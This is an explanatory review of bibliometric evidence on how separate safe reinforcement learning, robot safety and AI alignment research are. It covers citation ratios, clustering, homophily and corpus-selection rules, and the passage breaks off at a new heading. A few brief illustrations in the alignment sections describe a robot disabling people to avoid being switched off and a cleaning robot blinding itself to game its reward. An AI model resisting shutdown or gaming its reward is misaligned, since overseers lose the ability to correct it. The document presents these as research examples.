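# How Separate Are Safe Reinforcement Learning, Robot Safety and AI Alignment Research? The Bibliometric Evidence

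## The three literatures and what separation would mean

Safe reinforcement learning, robot safety and AI alignment are three bodies of research on keeping learning machines from doing harm. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds explicit safety constraints to that process and borrows heavily from control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems. Robot safety overlaps with human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of robots that work with, learn from or move among people. Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including those more capable than their overseers, pursue what people intend.

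Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers several ways to check how much these researchers read and work with one another. As of December 2026, however, no published study appears to have measured the gap between alignment and either safe RL or robotics. Researchers have mapped AI safety as a whole and measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics, so the conclusions here about the three literatures are mostly inferred from those related studies.

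### Safe RL and control theory

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the goal of safe RL as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, during training as well as after it. Researchers usually write this as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that Eitan Altman introduced in 1999. With one constraint it reads:

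$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and s and a are the state and the action at time step t. The reward is r, and the cost is c, which might be 1 whenever a robot enters a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. 𝔼 is the average over many runs of the policy, and d is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

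Because the constraint limits only the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes enter the forbidden area. Suppose d is 0.1, and a policy sends the robot into the forbidden area on the first step of one run in twenty, and never otherwise. The expected cost is 0.05, so the policy satisfies the constraint. A designer who can tolerate no violations needs a constraint that holds at every time step, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as stricter and harder to learn under.

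Many algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward and training on the difference. They raise λ when the policy's cost exceeds d and lower it when the cost is below d. The formalism has barely changed since. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both start from the same CMDP.

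Control-theoretic safety begins with a model of how a system moves and looks for a region that the system never has to leave. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe that region with a function h, which is positive inside it and zero on its edge. The function counts as a control barrier function if every state x meets the condition on the right:

$$\mathcal{C}=\{x: h(x)\ge 0\},\qquad \sup_{u\in U}\ \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

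Here 𝒞 is the safe set, u is a control input such as a motor torque, U is the set of available inputs, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that input. The supremum (sup) is the largest ḣ the controller can achieve. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge.

For a robot rolling towards a wall, let h be its distance in metres, the input its speed, and α(h) = h. The robot may then approach at up to two metres per second when it is two metres away and half a metre per second when it is half a metre away, and it must have stopped when it reaches the wall. Engineers use the condition as a filter, changing the ordinary controller's proposed action by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality. The guarantee covers every moment, whereas the CMDP constrains only an average,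 but it depends on the model of the motion. Ames and colleagues point out that noise and modelling errors can still push a system out of the safe set, and that the same condition then drives it back.

Researchers often combine safe RL with control theory. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues cite work from 2019 that constrained a learning agent with control barrier functions to keep a machine within its actuator limits. This overlap is a good reason to treat the two as one literature when asking how separate either is from alignment research.

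### Human-robot interaction

In both formulas, someone has already specified what the machine should do and what it must avoid. Much HRI research starts from the difficulty of writing that specification. Reward learning infers the goal from human behaviour or feedback, which can take many forms, such as a demonstration of the task, a choice between two recorded motions, or a push on the robot's arm.

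Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these signals into one formula. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options, made by a person who picks better options more often:

$$P(c\mid r)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)$$

The function ψ translates the person's choice into a robot motion, r is a candidate reward for motions, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the rewards that would have made the observed choice likely. In one example, a person prefers a path around a rug to a path across it. That rules out every reward under which crossing the rug is good, but it gives no information about the destination, because both paths end there.

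A robot can also learn what a person wants from being switched off. The person could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another signal, the changes that people make to the robot's surroundings. HRI comes closest to alignment in its work on reward learning, though it also covers other topics, such as how to make a robot's movements easy to read.

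### Alignment and its forums

Alignment researchers worry that a machine may stop people from switching it off. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward, who was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London, repeated an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has turned it off, so a policy that maximises coffee will include disabling anyone who tries. The robot does this without malfunctioning, because it is good at pursuing a goal that is slightly wrong. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* formally makes the general point that a reward which departs, even rarely, from the designers' true aims can lead to very bad outcomes.

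*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes aligning agents by learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a policy on it with reinforcement learning. HRI researchers use the same approach under the name reward learning, but the paper's proposal is aimed at much more capable systems.

Alignment also differs in where its researchers publish. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, a public forum, and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. According to *Alignment Newsletter 31*, the Alignment Forum's founders wanted a single online hub for the field; only members may post there, but everything also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can respond. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave speed as one reason for avoiding conferences, since even the fastest take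 about three months. The same article repeats three explanations that the AI professor David Krueger had heard from non-academic safety researchers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

### A shared list of problems

In 2016 a document appeared that researchers on both sides could cite. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

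- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that way it cleans faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn what counts as rubbish without asking the owner about every item.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with mopping, it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

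Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Safe exploration, a central topic in safe RL, is about the harm an agent can cause while learning, even if its objective is right. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the five problems, and their listed methods include limiting exploration to states from which the agent can recover. They found less earlier work on reward hacking, and their suggestions for it were exploratory. Their list therefore included both an established engineering topic and a much newer one, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, covered both again a year later.

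*Concrete Problems* also gives an early description of the gap. Its section on related efforts describes a "cyber-physical systems community", which had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system but had done little with modern machine learning, and a "futurist community", which was concerned with superintelligent AI and had not focused on modern machine learning. Amodei and colleagues placed their own work between the two. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the paper in the second sentence of their survey's introduction and call alignment complementary to safe RL, though one shared reference shows only that the fields are linked through that paper.

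In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) connect the problems by treating a person's values as the objective a system maximises and a person's critical needs as hard constraints it must never break. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave, so a system with a safety filter would specify a microwave-safe one. The mathematics from the robot and the wall also applies here, at least in outline. Yet eight years after *Concrete Problems*, Bajcsy and Fisac were still calling for the two communities to start working closely together.

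### Early reports of distance

Ward had worked at the Assuring Autonomy International Programme before turning to how AI can learn human values. He distinguished safety engineers, who set requirements for an autonomous system and gather evidence that it meets them, from "AI safety/longtermist" researchers, who study the consequences of AI that might surpass people. He wrote for readers in either field who wanted to understand the other. He thought that the longtermist researchers could use methods from safety engineering, and that engineers would gain from taking the problems of very capable systems seriously.

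A month earlier, Englander (2020) reported "very little acknowledgement" in either direction in *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, and added that the engineering community was much larger and more established. He also credited two organisations with recent joint workshops, so the two communities may already have been moving closer.

These reports deserve some weight because both men knew both groups. But the reports are not independent, since Ward's post refers to a talk by Englander, and neither man counted anything. Both were also discussing safety engineering, which overlaps with control-theoretic safety and robotics but is not the same as safe RL.

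A third complaint relates more closely to safe RL. A contributor to the Alignment Forum followed a link in an alignment newsletter to a paper called *Safe Policy Learning from Observations*, counted 34 uses of "safe" or "safety", and could not tell what the word meant. The contributor traced the term to a 2015 survey of safe RL, which used "safety" as people do in factories and on streets, to mean that nobody gets injured or killed. The contributor found no mention of existential risk, and admitted to having forgotten how many more people work on safety in this everyday sense.

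The meaning of "safe" varies widely. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, an alignment researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts an artificial general intelligence as safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Formally, this is a ceiling on a bad outcome, much like d in the CMDP, but an engineer who sets torque limits for a robot arm would not recognise it as a safety standard. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) has a footnote explaining that it uses "safety" in the AI safety sense of robustness to a badly specified reward, presumably because some readers might otherwise assume it meant something else.

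### Four kinds of separation

Two fields can be separate in at least four ways. Their papers may seldom cite each other. There may be few researchers who write in both fields or co-author papers with people in the other. The fields may use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. And their work may appear in different journals, conferences and forums.

Any of these kinds of separation can exist without the others. The puzzled forum contributor had the safe RL paper open, so only the vocabulary was a barrier. Ward himself moved between two communities that he described as not yet integrated. A co-authorship map could show someone like him as a link between them even if their papers never cited each other. Citations can also connect fields that use different names, as they do in reward learning. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*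 (2026) cites several papers from the main HRI conference and also "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", a paper central to alignment. A map based on words might still place "reward modeling" and "learning from corrections" some way apart. Comparing venues can also mislead, because a corpus of conference proceedings leaves out forum posts, even those that cite many robotics papers.

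Research areas that share a problem do not always share references either. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on two closely related tasks: reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, and evaluation metrics, which score outputs afterwards. Reward-model papers cite mostly one another and favour machine-learning venues, while papers on metrics spread their citations more evenly. The analysis assigned each cited paper to a field by looking for words such as "reward" or "metric" in its title or abstract. This is a crude test, but the pattern held across years.

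That is a direct citation count, but for the wrong pair of fields. The other candidates do not provide the count needed here either. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) charts the growth of the literature as a whole. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares research practices in safety engineering and alignment, such as independent verification, but does not count citations between the two.

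*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines the most closely related split that has been measured, between AI safety and AI ethics. It analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 83.1% homophily, meaning that 83.1% of links joined members of the same group. It defined AI safety research by its interest in scaled intelligence, deceptive behaviour and existential risk. Safe RL and robotics were not a separate group, so the figure does not measure their distance from alignment.

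## How the distance between research fields is measured

A figure such as 83.1%, like most measures of distance between fields, is hard to interpret without knowing how large the two groups are. All of these measures start from a corpus, meaning the set of papers a study counts and the rule for including them. Researchers then compare the papers' reference lists, authors or wording.

### Direct cross-citation

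The simplest measure counts how often papers in one field cite papers in the other. In an invented example, field S has 2,000 papers, field A has 1,000, and each paper contains 20 references to papers in the two fields. S's papers therefore contain 40,000 of these references, of which 800 go to A. A's papers contain 20,000, of which 2,000 go to S.

These counts need adjusting for size, because S has twice as many papers as A. If authors picked papers at random, 33% of S's references would go to A and 67% of A's would go to S. The actual shares are 2% and 10%. Dividing each share by its chance baseline gives ratios of 0.06 and 0.15, where 1 would mean that authors cited the other group as often as expected by chance. Relative to chance, S cites A less than A cites S, a difference that averaging the two ratios would hide.

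Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, write the ratio for citations from field i to field j as follows:

$$R_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{E_{ij}},\qquad E_{ij}=\frac{N_i}{N}\times\frac{N_j}{N}\times C$$

Cᵢⱼ is the number of citations from field i to field j, and C is the number of citations in the whole corpus. Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two fields, and N is the total number of papers. In the example, E is 13,333 in both directions, and dividing 800 and 2,000 by 13,333 gives 0.06 and 0.15 again.

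The formula and the shares agree only because papers in S and A have equally long reference lists. If A's papers had 40 references each and 10% of them still went to S, the formula would give 0.225 instead of 0.15, although researchers in A were no more interested in S. Comparing shares avoids this problem. Fields often differ in the length of their reference lists. *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (2012) reports that a cell biology paper may receive over ten times as many citations as a mathematics paper, and attributes such gaps mainly to this difference.

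Another baseline uses the number of references each field sends and receives. Franceschet and Colavizza (2020), in *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications*, multiply the total sent by one discipline by the total received by the other, then divide by the total for the corpus. For S and A, this gives almost the same ratios as before, 0.064 and 0.146. The choice of baseline matters more when one field's papers attract few citations, because the expected number from the other field is then low too. Across 30 disciplines and about 18 million publications, Franceschet and Colavizza found a correlation above 0.9 between citation flows and the size of the discipline, so a raw count of citations mostly measures size.

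Real ratios can be as low as the invented ones. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, compared papers from conferences on natural language processing (NLP), machine learning and computer vision. In 2022–2024, NLP papers cited vision papers at 0.06 times the rate expected by chance, and vision papers cited NLP papers at 0.11 times the chance rate. Vision papers cited machine-learning papers slightly more often than chance, at 1.12 times the expected rate, and papers in each field cited their own field about twice as often as chance.

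Counting direct citations also misses influence that passes through a third field. A paper in S may cite a general machine-learning paper that cites A. Franceschet and Colavizza trace such chains by dividing a paper's dependence equally among its references, then dividing each share among that reference's own references, and so on. If every paper has 20 references, a two-step chain carries only 1/400 of the first paper's dependence, but there are so many of these chains that they made up 42% of the total flow between and within disciplines. Two fields that rarely cite each other could therefore still depend a good deal on each other's work.

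### What happens when a field grows

If A then grows to 3,000 papers while S stays at 2,000, A accounts for 60% of all papers. If S's share of references to A also doubles from 2% to 4%, the ratio is 4/60, or 0.067. The gap has barely changed, even though papers in S cite A twice as often as before.

| Invented example | References | To the other field | Share | Chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
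| S to A, before growth | 40,000 | 800 | 2% | 33% | 0.06 |
| A to S, before growth | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 67% | 0.15 |
| S to A, after growth | 40,000 | 1,600 | 4% | 60% | 0.067 |
| A to S, after growth | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

The last row shows the opposite effect. A's papers still send 10% of their references to S, but S is now a smaller part of the combined literature, so the ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.25. A has moved closer to S if closeness means how readily researchers in A choose S's papers from those available, but not if it means how often A's papers cite S.

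The baseline can also be too high. If most of A's new papers came out last month, the papers in S could not have cited them, so 60% is too much to expect. A fairer calculation counts only the papers that were available when each citing paper was written.

Studies of AI as a whole also face the problem of growth. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, asked whether AI and the fields that study society were keeping pace with each other. Their project page, *evolution of AI*, reports that the social and behavioural sciences were not keeping up with the volume of AI research. A field can fall behind in this sense without citing AI less than before.

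A citation diversity index measures how widely a field cites other fields, but it cannot show which neighbouring field its authors have stopped citing. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. NLP authors had far more NLP papers to cite by 2022, which may explain part of the fall, though Wahle and colleagues found no such decline in most other fields.

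### What a citation means

A citation count treats all citations alike, whether the citing paper builds on the cited paper's method, mentions that paper as background or argues against it. A safe RL survey that mentions *Concrete Problems* in its introduction adds one link between the fields, and so does a paper that tries to solve one of the five problems.

Sorting citations by purpose would help, but it is hard to automate. Muntakim and colleagues used software to label links between papers with six relations, including "dispute". Three annotators checked 15 of the dispute links and judged only 63% correct. The software had often mistaken phrases like "in contrast to" for signs of disagreement, when authors usually use them to describe a difference in method.

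A missing citation is also weak evidence that two fields are separate. Researchers can pick up an idea from a talk or a textbook without citing the paper it came from. They also sometimes cite one paper when another would have been more relevant. Waltman, Boyack and colleagues treat this as noise in any citation-based measure in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (2019). Averaging over thousands of references reduces this noise, but it does not remove the effect of a habit that a whole field shares, such as citing the neighbouring field only in opening paragraphs.

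### Co-citation and bibliographic coupling

Two papers can also be related without either citing the other. Bibliographic coupling counts the references they have in common, and co-citation counts the later papers that cite both. Waltman and colleagues define the two measures like this:

$$r^{\mathrm{BC}}_{ij}=\sum_k c_{ik}\,c_{jk},\qquad r^{\mathrm{CC}}_{ij}=\sum_k c_{ki}\,c_{kj}$$

Here c with two subscripts is 1 if the first paper cites the second and 0 otherwise, and k runs over every paper in the database. If a safe RL paper and an alignment paper cite the same three papers on reinforcement learning, their coupling strength is 3. If two surveys later cite both papers, the pair's co-citation strength is 2.

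Coupling between two papers can be measured as soon as both are published, and it never changes afterwards. However, popular tools create links between unrelated work. Papers on robot arms and on chatbots may cite the same training algorithm even if the researchers don't know about each other's problems. Long reference lists also produce more matches, so three shared references out of 20 suggest a closer relationship than three out of 200.

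Co-citation depends on which papers later authors cite together. A survey that lists ten approaches to safety in one sentence links all ten, even if the researchers behind them have never read one another's work. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out that co-citation also leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet. This is a serious drawback for any study of changes after 2020.

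Bibliometricians disagree about which type of link best reflects how papers are related. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) prefers direct citation, on the grounds that indirect links should be less accurate. In a test that the 2023 comparison describes, Klavans and Boyack found direct citation better than either alternative. But Waltman and colleagues found bibliographic coupling better in cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics. The tests used different standards. Klavans and Boyack compared groups of papers with the reference lists of papers that cite at least 100 others, while Waltman and colleagues checked whether papers in the same group had similar titles and abstracts. There is no perfect classification of papers to check the results against. Direct citation is still the closest measure of whether two fields read each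 other, because the other two measures can be high even when the fields don't read each other.

### Citation clusters and modularity

Every measure described so far requires someone to decide in advance which papers belong to S and which to A. Clustering leaves that decision to an algorithm, which takes a network of citation links, tries many ways of dividing the papers into groups, and keeps the division with the best score. A researcher then names each cluster after reading some of its titles.

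A common score is modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as:

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number of links inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends that belong to papers in the group. The first term is the share of links inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if every paper kept its number of links but was linked to random papers.

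Before A grows in the invented example, 39,200 links are within S, 18,000 are within A, and 2,800 connect the two. The modularity of this division is (0.6533 − 0.4579) + (0.3000 − 0.1045), or 0.391. Fortunato and Barthélemy write that a value above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real groups.

But an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest modularity can reach the same value by chance. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) shows a purely random network in which an algorithm found a division with a modularity of exactly 0.391. In the example, 0.391 reflects a real preference for citing within the field because the groups were fixed before anybody counted the links. In the simulations in *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), maximising modularity always produced at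 least two communities above a very small network size, even after the links had been randomised. A study that reports clusters should therefore run the same search on randomised copies of its network.

Modularity can also hide a gap between fields. Fortunato and Barthélemy proved that maximising it may merge two groups if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links, even when all the members of each group link to one another and only one link connects the groups. In their example, 30 groups of five members each form a ring. Keeping the groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging them in pairs gives 0.888, so the algorithm wrongly merges them. On a map with two million links, the threshold is 1,000 internal links, or roughly 50 papers with 20 internal references each, so a young research area could be merged with a neighbouring one. *Community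 detection in graphs* (2009) adds that a few false links, which are common in real data, can be enough to merge two small groups.

Waltman and colleagues use a score that avoids this limit. Every pair of papers in the same cluster adds its relatedness minus a constant γ to the score, so raising γ produces more and smaller clusters. But the researcher has to choose γ, and two fields that share a cluster at one value may separate at another. A claim that safe RL and alignment form separate clusters is more convincing if it holds over a wide range of values.

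### Homophily and assortativity

Homophily is the share of links that fall within groups. It is simple to calculate, but a high value is easy to misread because large groups produce many internal links by chance. The links may be citations, but most studies of homophily in research use co-authorship.

Suppose two groups account for 75% and 25% of all link ends. If partners were chosen at random, both ends of a link would fall in the larger group 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and in the smaller group 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. Chance alone therefore gives a homophily of 62.5%. A measured 83% is about 20 points above that, which is much less striking than 83 points above zero. With groups of 90% and 10%, chance alone gives 82%, so a measured 83% would be almost no evidence of separation.

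Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, builds the correction into a single number, the assortativity coefficient:

$$r=\frac{H-B}{1-B}$$

H is the homophily and B is the chance baseline. B is the fraction of links that start in each group multiplied by the fraction that end there, summed over all groups. The coefficient is 0 for random mixing and 1 when no link crosses between groups. For the 75/25 example it is (0.83 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.55. The citations between S and A before A's growth have a homophily of 95% and a coefficient of 0.89.

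A network with lower homophily can be more strongly separated. Newman analyses data on sexual partnerships in San Francisco, where both partners belonged to the same racial group in 74% of couples. With four racial groups, random pairing would produce only about 31% same-group couples, so the coefficient is 0.62, which is higher than in the two-group example with 83% homophily.

Researchers can also estimate the baseline by simulation. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors while leaving the network unchanged, then separately rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Their 83.1% figure differed significantly from both baselines, but statistical significance means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with thousands of links even a small difference will be significant.

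Terms vary between studies. *The structure and function of complex networks* treats homophily and assortative mixing as the same thing. Newman also uses "assortative" for networks in which people with many links tend to connect to each other. A coefficient for this second kind of mixing does not measure whether two fields are separate.

### Paths between authors

In a co-authorship network, two people who have written a paper together are one hop apart. If a robotics student has published with her supervisor, and he has published with an alignment researcher, the student and the alignment researcher are two hops apart. The average shortest path between fields is the smallest number of hops between two researchers in different fields, averaged over all such pairs. Roytburg and Miller compare it with the average within each field. They also calculate a weighted version, in which frequent collaborators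 count as closer.

The average path length includes only pairs of authors connected by some path. If half the authors in one field have no path to the other, their pairs are excluded, and the average may look short. Reporting the share of all pairs within a given number of hops avoids this. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five hops, compared with 21.5% after they shuffled the field labels.

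In a co-authorship network, a single paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 pairs of collaborators, many of whom may never have spoken. One researcher who works in both fields can shorten the paths between hundreds of people who have no interest in each other's work.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations because they considered it a more direct sign of collaboration and found citations noisy and hard to interpret. They acknowledge that co-authorship misses how researchers influence each other through their papers. The two measures can give different results. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) describes AI research in neuroscience as integrated with the wider field in its citations but socially segregated. Robotics and alignment researchers may likewise use each other's papers without ever writing one together.

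### Shared terms and similar text

Text measures don't need references or author names, so they can include papers too new to have been cited. Term co-occurrence counts the titles or abstracts that contain both of two terms. Suppose that "constraint" appears in 900 of 3,000 abstracts and "reward" in 600. By chance, 180 abstracts would contain both. If 300 do, the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence is 1.67, and mapping software will place the two terms near each other. A researcher then looks for groups of terms that form separate regions on the map.

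Such a map depends heavily on vocabulary. It can join papers that use "safe" in different senses and separate papers that use different names for reward learning. The researcher's choice of which terms to include also affects the map, since common words such as "model" link nearly everything.

Embeddings reduce the dependence on exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is:

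$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The scale of each entry affects the cosine. The lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling the first entry of both raises it to 0.8. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that training does not determine these scales in some simple linear models, so the similarities are arbitrary. In others, the similarities depend on settings that the designers chose for different reasons. Steck and colleagues warn that deep models may have similar problems. A cosine of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a study should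 at least check whether its findings hold with a different embedding model.

Measuring distance by text and by citations can give quite different results for the same fields. Li and colleagues embedded papers from 13 AI conferences and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The subfields had clear boundaries in 2000–2009, but by 2020–2024 these had blurred and the regions for language and vision had merged, which Li and colleagues describe as full integration. Yet in Muntakim and colleagues' data for 2022–2024, language and vision were the pair that cited each other least. The two corpora differ, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts some distances, but much of the difference may be real, because researchers in both areas had adopted similar models and could do so without reading each other's papers.

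Text similarity can also understate contact between fields. For most pairs of fields, Muntakim and colleagues found more crossing in citations than in links based on text similarity, probably because authors cite papers for reasons other than a similar method. They label one paper a "direct extension" of another if the cosine similarity of the abstracts is at least 0.92 and the papers appeared no more than two years apart. Two papers can meet both conditions even if neither group of authors has heard of the other, so the label does not establish influence.

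## How the choice of papers decides whether a gap appears

Every paper in the invented example already belonged to either field S or field A. In a real study, researchers have to choose which papers to collect, and that choice can create or hide a gap before they count any citations.

One invented but ordinary test paper can illustrate how several admission rules work. Suppose that a university robotics lab published it in 2020 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. The researchers trained a robot arm to work beside people and used a CMDP to limit the average force with which it touches them. They report fewer violations than earlier algorithms produced. None of them has worked for an alignment organisation, and the only alignment paper they cite is *Concrete Problems*. Because the test paper is in no database, most verdicts on it are inferences from the published rules.

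### Admission by motivation

Riedel and Deibel announced the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. They aimed for near-complete coverage of the formal research that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 works. They added about 570 other items less systematically, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere.

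Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI (TAI) go well and contributed something to that challenge. The work did not have to mention TAI, but they left it out if its authors would probably have written it even if nobody worried about TAI. They generally excluded articles on the safety of autonomous vehicles and generally included articles on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence.

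The test paper would almost certainly be left out of the database, because a robot arm that hits people is a problem today and the lab would have written the paper anyway. This is an inference, but the treatment of autonomous vehicles supports it. Even if the paper got into the database, it would be missing from the charts under the rules, because Riedel and Deibel analysed only work from the 17 organisations.

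In the comments under the announcement, a machine-learning researcher questioned how the rule worked for borderline papers. The database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers robust, but left out a paper on common image corruptions that had the same first author and publication year and four times as many citations. The researcher said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The database also left out two well-known papers on verification (proving that a neural network behaves as required over a whole range of inputs), although it included similar work that the commenter had co-written.

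Riedel replied that the robustness papers would probably have appeared even without any concern about TAI. Riedel added the missing papers temporarily but expected to remove them at the next year's review. The commenter pointed out that about half of DeepMind's entries would then have to be removed too, since they covered almost the same topics. Riedel agreed that most of them should be.

The commenter then imagined that a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, had worked on verification and that academics had ignored them. The commenter argued that their papers would probably have qualified, but that the real verification papers looked like work that would exist anyway, because many academics were building on them. Riedel conceded that MIRI's papers would have been easier to admit, because they would have explained the connection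 to TAI, but concluded that they shouldn't have qualified either.

Once engineers have their own reasons to pursue an idea from alignment, the corpus excludes their papers on it. Those papers are among the most likely to link the two fields, so excluding them makes alignment look more isolated than it is.

Motivation is also hard to judge consistently. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had two language models decide whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in papers that had passed an initial screening. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Most papers passed this check, so the models would often have agreed by chance, which lowers κ. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.79.

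### Admission by a broad definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It counts research as AI safety if the main aim is to make AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, reward specification, alignment with human values, and monitoring and control. It also covers research on AI systems that interact well with people, which includes much of human-robot interaction (HRI).

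ETO could not have people read every AI paper, so it trained a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles from their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough labelling rules, mostly matches on keywords or dates, and used them to label the training data, which included thousands of articles that staff had not read. The classifier had a precision of 73.1%, so about 73 of every 100 articles it tagged were safety research according to the staff. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles.

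ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018–2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. If the classifier's error rates held throughout, about 12,100 of these would not be safety research, and it would have missed about 8,300 articles that are. The true total would be about 41,000, so the errors largely cancel out, but they may not in a small area such as safe RL, whose vocabulary the classifier might handle unusually well or badly. Precision across all AI research could also be lower than 73.1%, since ETO drew part of its labelled sample from safety-related conferences and workshops.

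The figures also change between releases. The 2018–2023 figures work out to about 13,500 articles with American authors, but ETO now lists 11,829 for 2019–2024. Because the field is growing, the drop probably reflects a change in the underlying data or methods.

The test paper would probably enter ETO's corpus, though this is again an inference. The arm is meant to work beside people without hurting them, which fits the definition well. However, ETO considers articles that stress gains on benchmarks less likely to qualify, and this rule of thumb counts against the paper. ETO's separate robotics classifier would presumably tag the paper too. Anyone could check a real paper's tags, because ETO offers both as an add-on to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work.

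Even this broad definition normally leaves out research agendas, and a paper that mainly reframes a problem is less likely to qualify. *Concrete Problems* is largely a research agenda, so ETO's rules would probably exclude it, even though it is one of the clearest links between safe RL and alignment.

The broad definition also brings in different institutions. ETO's ten most productive organisations for 2019–2024 include Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua University, Georgia Tech and the Technical University of Munich. The engineering company Robert Bosch contributed 93 articles. None of these five organisations is among Riedel and Deibel's 17.

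### Admission by citation

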